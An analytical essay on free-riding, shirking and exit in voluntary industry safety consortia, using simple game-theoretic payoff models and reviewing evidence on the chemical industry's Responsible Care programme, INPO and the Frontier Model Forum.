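# Free-riding and defection in voluntary industry safety consortia, and the sanctions and incentives that hold members together

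## What is a voluntary safety consortium, and what can a member withhold?

A voluntary safety consortium is a body that competing firms join by choice to share safety knowledge, set common standards or accept common restraints. Members fund it, supply it with people and information, and promise to behave in certain ways. Because no law requires them to belong, each can withhold some of these contributions.

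The US chemical industry's trade association, now the American Chemistry Council, launched Responsible Care in 1989, a code of environmental and safety practice that member companies must adopt. The owners of US nuclear power plants set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, to inspect one another's plants and share what they learned. AI developers founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and six of them (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) belonged to it in May 2026, when it published *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch a separate standards body, without government oversight, by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

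A firm that refuses to cooperate with a consortium can resign and go on trading, but it can escape a government regulator's statutory rules only by giving up the regulated business. The US nuclear industry has both kinds of body. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* describes INPO as a form of peer review in which the utilities oversee the institute and also let it press them for change, while the Commission, as regulator, keeps the statutory duty of oversight. The arrangement has lasted, with INPO writing a section of the Commission's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, which came out in May 2026.

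Trade associations are more similar to safety consortia, but they have traditionally lobbied for their industry and sold members services such as training and group discounts, neither of which requires a member to run its plants differently. Some associations also set safety standards, and combining the two roles can go badly. The American Petroleum Institute wrote safety standards for offshore drilling while it was the oil industry's main lobbyist. After the 2010 blowout in the Gulf of Mexico, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling concluded that the lobbying had compromised the standards. One industry representative told the commission that the standards had come to reflect the "lowest common denominator", meaning a level that almost any operator could already reach. The Frontier Model Forum states in *Our mission* that it does not lobby.

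A safety consortium works uncomfortably like a cartel, in that rivals meet, agree to hold back and worry about cheats. Cartel members restrict output or keep prices up to earn more from their customers, whereas consortium members are supposed to hold back from hazards. In practice, the two can be hard to tell apart. Lenox (2003), in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, notes that some antitrust experts suspect leading firms of using self-regulation to force out cheaper rivals. He also points out that antitrust law stops firms from jointly boycotting a competitor or raising its prices, which leaves a consortium with few ways to put pressure on a company that stays outside.

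### Why rivals form one

The most common motive is to protect a reputation that the firms share. Outsiders find it hard to judge how safe or clean a particular company is, so they judge the industry. In 1984 a gas release from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and Lenox reports that analysts saw the share prices of other chemical companies fall as well. Even companies that had already spent money on preventing accidents were affected. A company could not easily fix the problem alone by publishing its own figures, because nobody had comparable figures from its competitors and campaigners might use the disclosures against it. INPO's founders likewise recognised that what any one utility did affected all the others. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill observed that the whole airline industry suffers if passengers distrust one carrier.

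Using a 1999 survey, Nash, in *Industry Codes of Practice*, counted only about seven codes of environmental practice among the thousands of national trade associations in the United States. They appeared mainly in industries that the public thought were dangerous or unable to control themselves. Drug makers had no such code and no plans for one, although a 1998 study attributed more than 100,000 American deaths a year to the side effects of medicines. Nash hypothesizes that patients feel the benefit of a medicine directly, while a bulk chemical passes through several factories before anyone buys the finished product, so the public notices the chemical's risk but not its benefit. Seven codes are a small sample for testing this hypothesis.

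Fear of regulation is closely tied to reputation, because an industry that persuades legislators it polices itself may avoid rules that would cost more. The chemical association gave this as one reason for Responsible Care, arguing that self-regulation would cut pollution at a lower cost to both society and the companies. But Nash suggests that such codes mainly serve to deflect regulation. If she is right, a consortium can achieve all its founders' aims without making anyone safer.

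Pooling knowledge also saves members work, which would give them a reason to cooperate even if nobody outside were watching. INPO's SEE-IN programme screens reports of significant events at nuclear plants and passes on the lessons. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission told plant operators that the programme would save each utility from repeating the same analysis and let it concentrate on the events that mattered for its own plant. The Commission added that the programme could reach its full potential only if every utility supplied information and acted on the warnings.

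Some cases don't fit this account very well. The US textile manufacturers' association started an environmental programme in 1992, chiefly to set its members' cloth apart from cheap imports. Joining was optional, and about a third of the members took part. They tended to be suppliers of clothing brands that had their own codes, such as Levi's and The Gap. These suppliers wanted to stand out from their industry rather than repair its reputation, as the chemical companies had wanted to do.

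### What a member gives

A contribution is whatever a member puts into the common effort. It can be money, staff, information, compliance with a standard, or restraint. Members can check some contributions much more easily than others.

Money is the simplest thing for a member to withhold, and an unpaid fee soon shows up in the accounts. The Frontier Model Forum required each firm to commit to at least three years of financial support, according to its *Membership* page as of September 2024. Missing staff are nearly as easy to notice. INPO's inspection teams usually have about 20 members, some of them on loan from the industry, according to the Oil & Gas Journal. Everyone on the team can see who turned up, but it is harder to tell whether a utility lent its best engineer or the one it could most easily spare.

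Members can withhold information in ways that are hard to detect. If an operator reports no failed valves to INPO, the other members cannot tell whether it had none or kept a failure to itself, unless the failure comes to light some other way. Firms may keep quiet for ordinary commercial reasons. According to the Frontier Model Forum, they may fear that what they share will bring a regulatory penalty, legal liability or a competitive disadvantage.

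Compliance with a standard mostly happens on a member's own premises, where rivals don't normally have access. The National Association of Chemical Distributors, whose members sell and deliver chemicals that other companies make, therefore brought in an outside auditor. Nash reports that from January 1999, members had to undergo an on-site check every three years. The auditor confirmed that a distributor had the right management practices in place, such as a documented procedure for unloading hazardous chemicals from trucks, but did not assess how well they worked. A group of chemical manufacturers wanted to know how the trucks were actually unloaded, so it paid for a second kind of inspection.

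Restraint means giving up something profitable, such as a product launch or a customer. In its 2024 criteria, the Forum asked applicants to show that they had safety reviews that might delay or suspend a model's release. A company can produce evidence that it has such a review, but it is much harder for a competitor to tell whether the review has ever delayed or stopped a release, because a cancelled launch may leave no public trace and a late one may be late for commercial reasons. Restraint is easier to check when firms agree on specific terms in advance, but the Forum's criterion sets no date, threshold or model.

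### How a firm can fail the others

Free-riding is benefiting from others' contributions while giving less than one's share. A firm can free-ride from inside or outside the consortium. Exit is leaving the consortium or declining to join it. Shirking is staying a member without doing what membership requires. Defection is breaking a cooperative arrangement, whether by shirking or exit.

These terms overlap, but Lenox helps to distinguish them by sorting firms according to whether they take part in the programme and, separately, whether they do the work.

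| | Stays outside | Takes part |
|---|---|---|
| Does the safety work | Loner | Leader |
| Does not do it | Free rider | Laggard |

Lenox uses "free rider" only for firms outside the programme. His laggards are shirkers, but in the wider sense they are free-riding too, since they benefit from a reputation that the leaders built. Loners may have unselfish reasons for opting out. Some run a good safety programme of their own that the common one would disrupt, and some think the other members would be bad company.

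A firm that never joins shares the benefit without contributing, but if it is small the others may hardly notice. Leaving is more serious, for two reasons. A leading member that resigns takes its money and credibility with it, and Lenox thinks that losing the largest firms would probably have caused Responsible Care to collapse. Resigning also lets a firm escape punishment, because a consortium's penalties bind only firms that choose to remain members. Where every firm belongs, free-riding can only take the form of shirking. This was true in the early 1980s of utilities with a nuclear plant in operation or under construction, all of which belonged to INPO, according to *INPO status and evaluation program*.

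Taking information without giving any is the hardest failure to classify. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement on sharing information about threats to AI models, weaknesses in them and dangerous capabilities. *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* describes the agreement as voluntary and as one that "enables" its signatories to share. On that description, a company could read everything its competitors sent, send nothing back, and break no rule. It would be free-riding but not strictly shirking, because membership did not require it to share. The Forum reports that its members have shared material and improved their safeguards as a result, but it reports this only for the group, so it is unclear how evenly they contributed.

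### Public goods and club goods

How much a firm can get without contributing depends on what kind of benefit the consortium produces.

A published safety method is a public good, meaning that nobody can be kept from using it and one company's use leaves no less for others. For example, in April 2025 the Frontier Model Forum introduced a series of technical reports on frontier AI safety frameworks, the written rules by which a developer tests its most capable models and decides what precautions they need. A company that has never paid the Forum a fee can read and use the reports. If firms considered only their own finances, each would prefer to let another company pay for the research.

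Reading a members-only incident report uses nothing up, but the consortium can decline to send it to outsiders. That makes it a club good, a shared benefit from which non-members can be excluded. The jailbreaks that the Forum's members exchange (inputs that get a model past its safeguards) are also club goods, kept among members because publishing them would help people who want to misuse the models. A club good gives outsiders a reason to join and pay, but no reason to contribute once they are in, unless the consortium is also willing to cut off members who only read.

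An industry's reputation is a public good for the firms in it. A chemical company that spent nothing on safety benefits from lighter rules and calmer neighbours as much as one that spent millions. But one careless firm can ruin the reputation of all the rest, whereas a firm that ignores a published method does the method no harm. Lenox therefore treats reputation as a commons, like a fishery or grazing land.

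Treating safety information as a club good can hurt the members themselves. Withholding an incident report from an outsider punishes it for not joining, but if the outsider then has an accident that the report would have prevented, the members suffer too. The Frontier Model Forum said in February 2026 that it intended to try sharing information with AI companies that are not members. That makes sense if the aim is to prevent accidents, but it weakens one reason to join.

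Leading firms sometimes try to solve the problem by teaching customers, regulators and campaigners to tell members from non-members. If they succeed, only members benefit from their good reputation, which becomes a club good. The plan depends on members actually being safer than other firms.

### Adverse selection and moral hazard

Membership of a safety consortium can work rather like insurance. Lenox gives the example of a lawsuit, in which a company that follows the same code as its competitors can argue that it was not wilfully negligent, even if its record is worse than average.

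Adverse selection is the tendency of poor performers to join because membership hides how they differ from good ones. The worst performers benefit most from this, so they have a strong incentive to join if nobody screens applicants. Good performers may then decide that membership does not help their reputation and stay away, leaving the association's members worse on average than the firms outside it.

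Moral hazard is the tendency to reduce effort when effort is not observed or when membership gives protection. It can affect firms that joined in good faith. Once a company has the benefit of the badge and no one checks its conduct, the next safety investment costs as much as before but brings in less. If courts measure diligence by industry norms, members who cut their safety spending also lower the standard by which courts will later judge them.

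## Why would a firm leave or withhold when it gains from cooperation?

Suppose six equal-sized firms form a safety consortium. Each contribution costs the firm that makes it 10 (say, in millions of dollars a year) and gives every firm in the industry, including that one, a benefit of 3. The industry gains from each contribution because the total benefit of 18 exceeds the cost of 10.

The firm that pays gets back only 3 of the 18, so it ends up 7 worse off than if it had kept its money, however many others contribute.

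| Firms contributing | Each contributor nets | Each non-contributor nets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | −7 | 3 |
| 2 | −4 | 6 |
| 3 | −1 | 9 |
| 4 | 2 | 12 |
| 5 | 5 | 15 |
| 6 | 8 | – |

If all six firms contribute, each nets 8. A firm that stops while the other five continue nets 15. Every firm has this same incentive to stop, but if they all do, each gets 0. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Managers may want the consortium to succeed and still find that their own firm does better by not contributing.

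Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that self-interested members of a large group will not contribute to a benefit they all share unless someone compels them or gives them a separate reason. Economists call such a reason a selective incentive, a reward or penalty that depends on whether the individual firm contributes. Olson thought small groups might provide the benefit without one.

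### How large a group holds together without penalties

Now suppose that the members of a consortium decide together, instead of each firm deciding alone, and contribute only if that leaves them better off as a group. Three members would not contribute, because each would pay 10 and receive 9. With four members, each would receive 12 for the same payment, a gain of 2, so they would contribute. The two firms outside the consortium would also receive 12 each, without paying.

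This group of four is stable. If a member leaves, the remaining three stop contributing and the leaver gets 0 instead of 2. Neither outsider gains by joining, because its payoff would fall from 12 to 5. A group of five is not stable, because the other four would still find it worthwhile to contribute after one left, and the leaver's payoff would rise from 5 to 12. A group of six is also unstable, because a leaver's payoff would rise from 8 to 15.

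The six firms could threaten to disband if anyone left, but the threat is hard to believe because each of the five remaining firms could earn 5 by carrying on. If one firm left a group of four, the other three really would disband, because each would lose 1 by continuing.

This test comes from research on cartels. In *On the stability of collusive price leadership*, d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues (1983) modelled an industry in which some firms restrict output to keep the price up while the rest sell as much as they like at that price. The outsiders always earn more per firm than the members. The economist George Stigler had already remarked that the promoter of a merger can expect from each firm "almost every encouragement, in fact, except participation". But d'Aspremont and colleagues proved that with a finite number of firms, all with the same costs, some cartel is always stable,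 because a member that leaves lowers the price it hoped to profit from. The stable cartel may be very small. In their numerical example, it has exactly three members, whether the industry has four firms or four hundred.

Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, similarly found that treaties, which no outside authority can enforce, achieve little when many countries share the resource. The six-firm example adapts one from his later work. Under the general rule given by Karp and Simon (2012) in *Participation Games and International Environmental Agreements*, the size of the stable group is the cost of a contribution divided by the benefit it brings to one party, rounded up. Here 10 divided by 3 is 3.33, so the stable group has four members. The size of the industry makes no difference, so with sixty firms and the same costs and benefits, four would contribute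 and fifty-six would free-ride.

Under this rule, lowering the cost of safety can reduce the industry's total gain. If a contribution cost 8 instead of 10, three firms would be enough to make cooperation worthwhile, so the stable group would shrink to three. The total gain would fall from 32 to 30, even though full cooperation would be worth 60 rather than 48.

Karp and Simon, however, think that groups can be large. They prove that no more than three parties will join if each can vary its effort and the cost of each extra unit rises at a constant or increasing rate (assuming that benefits are proportional to total effort and that the first units are cheap enough for a party to consider alone). But costs often rise in steps, as when a firm exhausts one technology and has to turn to a more expensive one, and then a stable group can be any size.

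For example, suppose the six firms could also adopt a second, much bigger safety measure, which costs each adopting firm 51 and benefits every firm by 10. Five members would not adopt it, since each would pay 51 and receive 50, but six would, since each would receive 60. The sixth firm's membership therefore leads the other five to make a large extra effort. Members now net 17 and a leaver would get 15, so all six stay. This result depends heavily on the numbers. If the second measure cost 49 or 54, the sixth firm would do better outside.

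Partial cooperation can have the same effect. Colombo, Labrecciosa and Long (2021), in *A Dynamic Analysis of International Environmental Agreements under Partial Cooperation*, find that a coalition can be large when its members cooperate only partially. In the six-firm example, suppose that members count one another's benefits at half their value. Five members would value each contribution at 9, less than its cost of 10, and would not contribute. Six members would value it at 10.5 and would contribute. No member would then leave, because the other five would stop contributing.

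These calculations treat the firms as identical, so they give the number of members but not which firms will join. Since an outsider gets 12 and a member 2, each firm has reason to wait for four others to go first. The calculations also assume that members do what the group decides, but a group that no member gains by leaving can still fail because of shirking. If one of the four secretly withheld its contribution, it would net 9 instead of 2, and the other three would each have a net loss of 1.

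### What it takes to keep all six

A member of the full group gains 7 by withholding, so a penalty will deter withholding if the expected loss is at least 7. If the consortium catches one breach in four, the fine has to be 28. The expected penalty need not rise with the size of the group, since a member always loses a net 7 by contributing.

A fine of 28 would be hard to collect because it is more than three times what membership is worth in a period, and a firm that is free to resign would rather resign than pay. The fine works only if the firm has handed over the money in advance or something else prevents it from leaving.

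The consortium could instead make leaving less attractive. A leaver gets 15 because it still enjoys everything that the other five produce. If they can withhold at least 7/15 of this, or just under half, the leaver gets no more than the 8 it had as a member. A group of four that wants to attract a fifth firm must be able to withhold a larger share, at least 7/12, because that firm would get 12 outside and only 5 inside. The last member is therefore easier to attract than earlier ones. A consortium that mainly publishes research or improves the industry's reputation may not be able to withhold enough in either case.

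Exclusion deters members from leaving but not from shirking, since a shirker keeps the full benefit of 15 unless the consortium catches and expels it. When only one breach in four is detected, a shirker facing expulsion loses 3.75 on average, less than the 7 it gains. For expulsion to deter shirking within a single period, the chance of being caught would have to be at least 7 in 15.

The prospect of future dealings can also hold the group together. Suppose that the firms face the same choice every year and that any breach ends cooperation for good. A cheat gets 15 once and nothing afterwards. A loyal member gets 8 every year. If firms value next year's money at a fraction *d* of this year's, the loyal member's income is worth

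8 + 8*d* + 8*d*² + … = 8 / (1 − *d*),

which is at least 15 when *d* is 7/15 or more.

Most companies appear to meet this condition easily, since they value next year's profit at much more than half of this year's. But *d* also reflects the chance that there will be a next year, and a firm that expects a takeover or bankruptcy may care little about next year's profit. One impatient member is enough to break the pact. *Collusive Price Leadership Among Firms with Different Discount Factors* (Liu, 2024) describes how price-fixing firms can avoid this by letting the less patient ones start with the largest share of the market and gradually give it up to the others. A safety consortium has no market shares to hand out, but it might give an impatient member its benefits early.

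The threat to end cooperation for good is also hard to believe, because after a breach all six firms would do better to forgive it and earn 8 each than to carry out the threat and earn nothing. One of Barrett's two treaty models therefore allows only punishments that the parties would not later want to renegotiate. With that restriction, repeated dealing improved little on his pessimistic result.

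### When one firm is much larger

Suppose one of the six firms is four times the size of the others and gains 12 from each contribution instead of 3. It will pay 10 to gain 12 even if no other firm contributes. Olson called a group with such a member "privileged", and he noticed that the small members tend to exploit the large one. Here the five small firms get 3 each and pay nothing.

The industry still gets only one contribution out of a possible six. The large firm could pay small firms for more, since each further contribution is worth 12 to it and would cost a small firm a net 7. Any payment between 7 and 12 would leave both better off, as long as the large firm can check that it gets what it pays for. It can easily fund more researchers, but it cannot write an honest report of an accident at another firm's plant, and it may not be able to tell whether the owner has done so.

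Walker (2001), in *An Institutional Analysis of Environmental Self-Regulation*, used Olson's argument to predict that industry programmes would succeed either in industries with few firms or where selective incentives exist. This was a theoretical prediction rather than a finding. The six-firm example is a reason for caution about the few-firms condition, because cooperation among all six fails even though six is a small number.

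### Information that helps a rival

A firm may withhold information even though sharing what it already has might seem easier than contributing in other ways. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003) explain why in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, using a model in which two firms each decide how much to spend on protecting their computers. If one firm shares what it learns, the other benefits from a fraction of that firm's spending.

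In the simplest case, a dollar's worth of shared knowledge replaces a dollar of the recipient's own spending. Suppose each of two firms would spend $100 on security by itself. If an outside body makes both share half of what they know, each spends about $67 and is as secure as before, because it also gets about $33 worth of knowledge from the other.

Now suppose the first firm openly stops sharing. The second must spend 100 again. The first still benefits from half of that spending through the information it receives, so it needs to spend only 50, about 17 less than when both shared. The second firm gets nothing in return for its information, and if it stops sharing too, both spend 100. Gordon and colleagues conclude that if firms can choose how much to share, the only equilibrium is for neither to share anything.

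In the model, a firm gains nothing when the other suffers a breach, so this result does not depend on malice. If a firm could win the victim's customers, it would have another reason to keep quiet. However, the firms choose only once, so neither can respond to the other's silence by withholding information the next year.

Gordon and colleagues propose that the sharing body charge each firm for the other firms' actual losses, and pay it a fixed subsidy equal to the losses those firms would be expected to suffer if everyone shared fully and spent the right amount. Each firm would then care about the others' losses as much as its own. To run this scheme, the body would have to verify every loss and know how likely each breach had been. It would have to get this information from firms that were already reluctant to share.

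Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, are more optimistic because they assume that sharing can make customers more willing to buy. They model two firms that sell similar products and compete on price. When one shares security information, customers trust the other firm's product more, and that firm can raise its price. The first firm can then raise its own price too, so it gains from helping its competitor.

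In Gal-Or and Ghose's model, firms share more information when their products are close substitutes, because they then gain more from softer price competition. Larger firms also share more. Gal-Or and Ghose assume that the damage from leaks eventually outweighs the benefit of sharing, so firms never share everything. If sharing lowers the other firm's demand instead of raising it, they share nothing.

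Both papers are theoretical, and which one fits an industry better depends on how customers respond to sharing. The optimistic result requires customers to notice that firms are sharing and to be reassured by it. Firms in that model also profit partly from higher prices, so what benefits the consortium may not benefit its members' customers. I expect the price effect to be weaker where firms compete mainly to be first with a new product, though neither model covers that case.

 

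### Restraint and market share

A firm that breaks a promise to hold back a product saves the cost of waiting and can also take customers from the firms that are still waiting. Suppose it takes business worth 2 from each of the other five. Defection then brings 25 instead of 15, and the gain from it rises from 7 to 17. If the consortium catches one breach in four, the fine has to be at least 68 to deter defection. Repeated dealing deters it only if firms value a payoff next year at 17/25 (0.68) or more of the same payoff this year.

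Exclusion no longer deters defection. Even if the other members cut the defector off from the entire safety benefit, it keeps new customers worth 10, which is more than the 8 it would get by staying.

Cartels face an extreme form of this problem. In *Quasi-monopolies*, d'Aspremont and Gabszewicz note that a member that slightly undercuts the agreed price should attract the whole market. This assumes that customers see no difference between the products and switch at once, which is less likely when products are complicated or customers have long contracts.

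Heavier losses for the other members can hold a pact together if everyone can see a breach immediately. If a defector took 6 from each of the others, they would lose 1 each by continuing to wait, so they would launch their products too. A firm that foresees this expects to get 0 from defecting, so it stays. But if the others need even one period to react, the defector collects 45 before they do.

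### Breaches that come to light late, or never happened

Repeated dealing works well in the basic example because everyone sees a breach as soon as it happens. If a breach takes four years to discover, the cheat collects 15 four times before it loses anything. Firms would then have to value next year at 0.83 of this year for the threat to deter them, compared with 0.47 when discovery takes one year. If the consortium instead has a one-in-four chance of catching a cheat each year, the figure is 7/9, or 0.78.

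Punishing a loyal member by mistake can also destroy much of the value of cooperation. An accident can result from neglect or bad luck, and competitors may see only the accident. Suppose firms value next year at 0.9 of this year, and permanent cooperation is worth 80 to each. If there is a one-in-ten chance every year that they wrongly accuse a loyal member and end the arrangement for good, its value to each firm falls to about 42, even though nobody has cheated. Milder penalties would waste less, and the political scientist Elinor Ostrom found that long-lasting fisheries and irrigation schemes tend to start with small penalties.

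### Holding off the law

The threat of a law can give a firm a reason to contribute to self-regulation if its own contribution decides whether the law passes. This is true even though free-riders also escape the law when self-regulation holds it off.

Suppose a law would cost each of the six firms 9, and legislators will refrain from passing it only if all six contribute. A firm that withdraws saves 10 but loses 3 in benefit and 9 to the law, so it stays. The law must cost each firm at least 7 to keep it from withdrawing. If five contributions are enough to satisfy the legislators, the sixth firm can withdraw safely and leave the others to prevent the law.

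Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (1998), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, developed a fuller model of this situation. Firms first decide how far to cut their pollution voluntarily. Consumers then decide whether organising to lobby for a stricter law is worth the trouble and expense. If the firms have cut enough, consumers don't lobby.

Maxwell and colleagues show that firms might choose a fairly large cut if they acted together, but cannot sustain it if each decides alone. Each firm would rather do nothing and let consumers lobby for a law, because the other firms' cuts will already have made that law milder. Smaller cuts can survive, since each firm knows that its own withdrawal would trigger the lobbying. But if consumers find it too hard to organise, firms have no reason to make any cut.

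The effect of the number of firms on cooperation is unclear. More firms make free-riding worse, but they may also change how much the industry has to do to keep consumers from lobbying. Maxwell and colleagues cite Arora and Cason, who found that voluntary cuts were more likely in industries that a few large firms did not dominate. That finding fits poorly with the idea that small groups cooperate best.

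Maxwell and colleagues also tested whether the threat of regulation makes firms cut pollution. Between 1987 and 1992, American factories reduced their releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 40%, although no regulation required it. Releases per dollar of goods produced were lower in states where more people belonged to conservation groups. The researchers used membership as a measure of the threat of regulation and adjusted for the possibility that pollution affects membership. But firms in those states may have feared boycotts or angry neighbours as much as new laws. The figures are also state totals, so they cannot show whether some firms made the cuts while others did nothing.

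The model also assumes that a voluntary cut is permanent, as it might be if a firm has built cleaner equipment into its factory. A promise to follow a code of practice is easier to reverse. Once the bill has failed and legislators have turned to other issues, the firm faces its original choice again and would gain 7 by withholding.

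## What happened when the chemical industry's safety programme had no sanctions?

The US chemical industry ran Responsible Care for the programme's first decade without expelling any company for ignoring it. For most of that time, chemical plants had to report their toxic emissions to the government, so researchers could compare members with non-members and check whether the programme had changed anything.

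The chemical industry badly needed a better reputation. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), cite polls in which favourable opinion of chemical companies fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, while unfavourable opinion rose from 40% to 58%. The 1984 Bhopal accident caused much of this decline.

About 180 companies belonged to the trade association in the late 1990s, and they produced most of the industry's output. Members had to adopt Responsible Care, so a company that rejected the programme had to leave the association, which was the industry's main lobbying body. However, a company could adopt the programme, do very little, and keep its membership.

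The programme had ten guiding principles and six codes, which together listed more than 100 management practices. The codes did not specify what results companies should achieve. For example, the pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but set no amount. King and Lenox point out that a company could meet this requirement by using less paper in its offices.

Each year, members assessed their own progress and sent the association a report signed by the chief executive. Nobody from outside had to check it. The association's policy was to expel any company that persistently broke the codes, but it had never done so by the time King and Lenox wrote, and one board member called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

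The programme had no sanctions partly because antitrust law limited the penalties an association could impose. Nash adds that an association risks alienating its members if it starts to regulate them, since companies can get many of the benefits of its lobbying without belonging.

The association relied on embarrassment instead of sanctions. It held thousands of meetings a year, and a chief executive whose company was behind might have to admit it in front of competitors. Some scholars expected this to be enough because poor performers would give in to peer pressure, come to share the values in the codes, or learn from better-run companies how to cut waste cheaply.

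### Did members pollute less?

King and Lenox tested this with emissions reports from 1987 to 1996, covering 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms. Only 130 of these firms belonged to the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the plants.

King and Lenox weighted each plant's chemical releases by toxicity. A simple total in pounds would have been misleading, because the reports covered everything from food colouring to phosgene, which armies have used as a weapon. For the weights, they used the government's thresholds for reporting accidental spills, which are one pound for the most dangerous substances and 5,000 pounds for relatively harmless ones, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol.

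They then estimated how much a plant of a given size would normally release, separately for each line of business and each year:

expected emissions = *a* + *b* × size + *c* × size²

Size here means the number of employees. A plant that released more than this formula predicted counted as dirty for its type, even if its total emissions were small. To score a whole company, King and Lenox averaged its plants' scores, giving more weight to larger plants.

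Members were dirtier than other companies in the same sectors, and they were also more likely to be in dirty sectors. The second tendency was much stronger. Membership had a correlation of 0.27 with the dirtiness of a company's sectors, compared with 0.08 with its emissions relative to those sectors. Large companies, well-known companies and companies that mainly made chemicals also joined more often.

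Dirty companies did not rush into the programme, although this pattern looks like adverse selection. Firms that joined or left after 1990 did not differ measurably from existing members. King and Lenox warn that members may have looked dirty because they reported their emissions more carefully. Members may also have produced more per employee, in which case a formula based on employee numbers would predict too little pollution for their plants.

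Members also reduced their emissions more slowly than comparable non-members. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. King and Lenox compared the years before and after the programme began and found that non-members had started improving faster, while members continued at about their old rate. One explanation they offer is that the programme drew the attention of campaigners and regulators to the companies that had stayed out.

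The evidence that membership slowed improvement is weaker than the evidence that it did not help. King and Lenox repeated their analysis with fixed effects, which compare each company with itself to remove permanent differences between companies. The gap in relative improvement between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. Most members had belonged throughout 1990–1996, so this test relied on the few that joined or left, whose performance did not change noticeably when they did. In the before-and-after comparison, the gap remained significant even with fixed effects, but that comparison had only three years of data from before the programme.

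Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, reached a harsher conclusion using data on 3,278 plants up to 2001. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with an equivalent plant outside the programme. Pollution at all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the estimated increase was equivalent to roughly four years of average reductions.

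Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's main concern was that companies choose whether to join. If companies that find it hard to cut pollution are the ones that join, a simple comparison will make the programme look responsible for problems they already had. The researchers therefore looked for something that would affect whether a company joined but not how much a particular plant polluted, such as the characteristics of the company's other plants. In an earlier version of the work, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, they give the example of Dow Chemical facing local pressure to clean up a plant in New Jersey. That pressure would make it cheaper for Dow to join the programme, but would not directly lead it to clean up a plant in Louisiana.

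This reasoning fails if Dow uses what it learned in New Jersey to clean up its operations in Louisiana. But that would credit the programme with improvements it did not cause, so it would not explain why members looked worse.

The size of the effect is uncertain. The earlier version used fewer plants and found no reduction on average, and only some of its calculations showed an increase of 7–9% in air pollution per employee. In its unadjusted figures, this measure fell by 11.8% a year for members and 2.6% a year for non-members between 1990 and 2000. The unfavourable estimates therefore depend on how the researchers adjusted for differences between the two groups of plants. Some adjustment is necessary, because King and Lenox found that dirty plants tend to improve faster whether or not they are members, perhaps because they have more cheap improvements left to make.

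### What happened to the industry's reputation

Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008) measured how an accident at one company affected the share prices of others, and whether the programme changed that effect.

The researchers searched news reports from 1980 to 2000 for fires, explosions and chemical leaks, and kept 92 accidents that had injured or killed someone. They left out Bhopal because it was so extreme. They estimated how the shares of each of 735 firms with chemical operations usually moved with the stock market, then calculated how far the shares differed from that pattern in the five days after an accident. For example, if the market rose by 1% and a share that normally kept pace with it did not move, they counted a loss of 1%.

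Before Bhopal, an average accident cost other firms in the same line of business about 0.3% of their share value. Between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care, the loss was about 1.1%. After the programme began, it was negligible. For a company worth $10 billion, the first two losses would be about $30 million and $110 million.

Barnett and King found that the time since Bhopal explained little of the improvement, which suggests that it was not simply due to fading memories of the disaster. They also found that the improvement was in the reaction to accidents at member companies. Before the programme, an accident at a company in the trade association did more harm to the rest of the industry than an accident elsewhere, but it no longer did once the programme had started. A general return of confidence in chemicals should have softened the reaction to all accidents.

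Members received no more protection than non-members. When a member had an accident, the calmer reaction benefited companies that had never joined as much as those that had adopted every code. The programme's effect on reputation was therefore a public good for the industry.

If members polluted as much as ever while investors worried less about them, the programme may have protected the industry's reputation without improving its conduct. Barnett and King lean towards this view. They suggest that the programme worked through communication, since its first code required companies to explain their risks to people living nearby. Companies gave thousands of plant tours, and the association spent millions of dollars on advertising. One city manager who had toured an Exxon plant said he no longer had his earlier fears and that the company's openness mattered a great deal to him.

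Barnett and King did not measure how much any company communicated, so this explanation is plausible and fits the share prices, but they did not test it directly. Their calculations also explain only 1–2% of the variation in share prices. Barnett and King had not expected more, because so much other news affects a company's shares in any given week.

The pollution studies measure what plants release in normal operation, while Barnett and King measure how investors respond to accidents. A company can have high routine emissions and still be good at preventing explosions. To judge whether the industry deserved its better reputation, we would need to know whether members had fewer accidents.

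### Fewer accidents, but not less pollution

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimated that membership in the programme prevented about 3 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69%. They studied 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001, a sample similar to the one in their earlier study, which found that membership increased pollution.

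The raw figures in Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's slides, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, show that members' plants had 1.59 accidents a year per 100 plants, compared with 1.12 for other plants. An accident counted if it killed someone or put at least three people in hospital. But the researchers concluded that members' plants were much more dangerous to begin with, and that without the programme they would have had 4.31 accidents per 100 plants instead of an estimated 1.32.

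The estimate implies that, without the programme, members' plants would have been almost four times as prone to accidents as non-members' plants actually were, which is a lot to infer. It relies on the fact that joining cost less for companies that had to cut hazardous air pollutants by law, since they would have had to do some of the work anyway. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran assume that having a high share of these pollutants affects accidents only by making companies more likely to join. Even if that is true, the result is statistically significant only at the 10% level, and they found no significant effect on fatal accidents alone.

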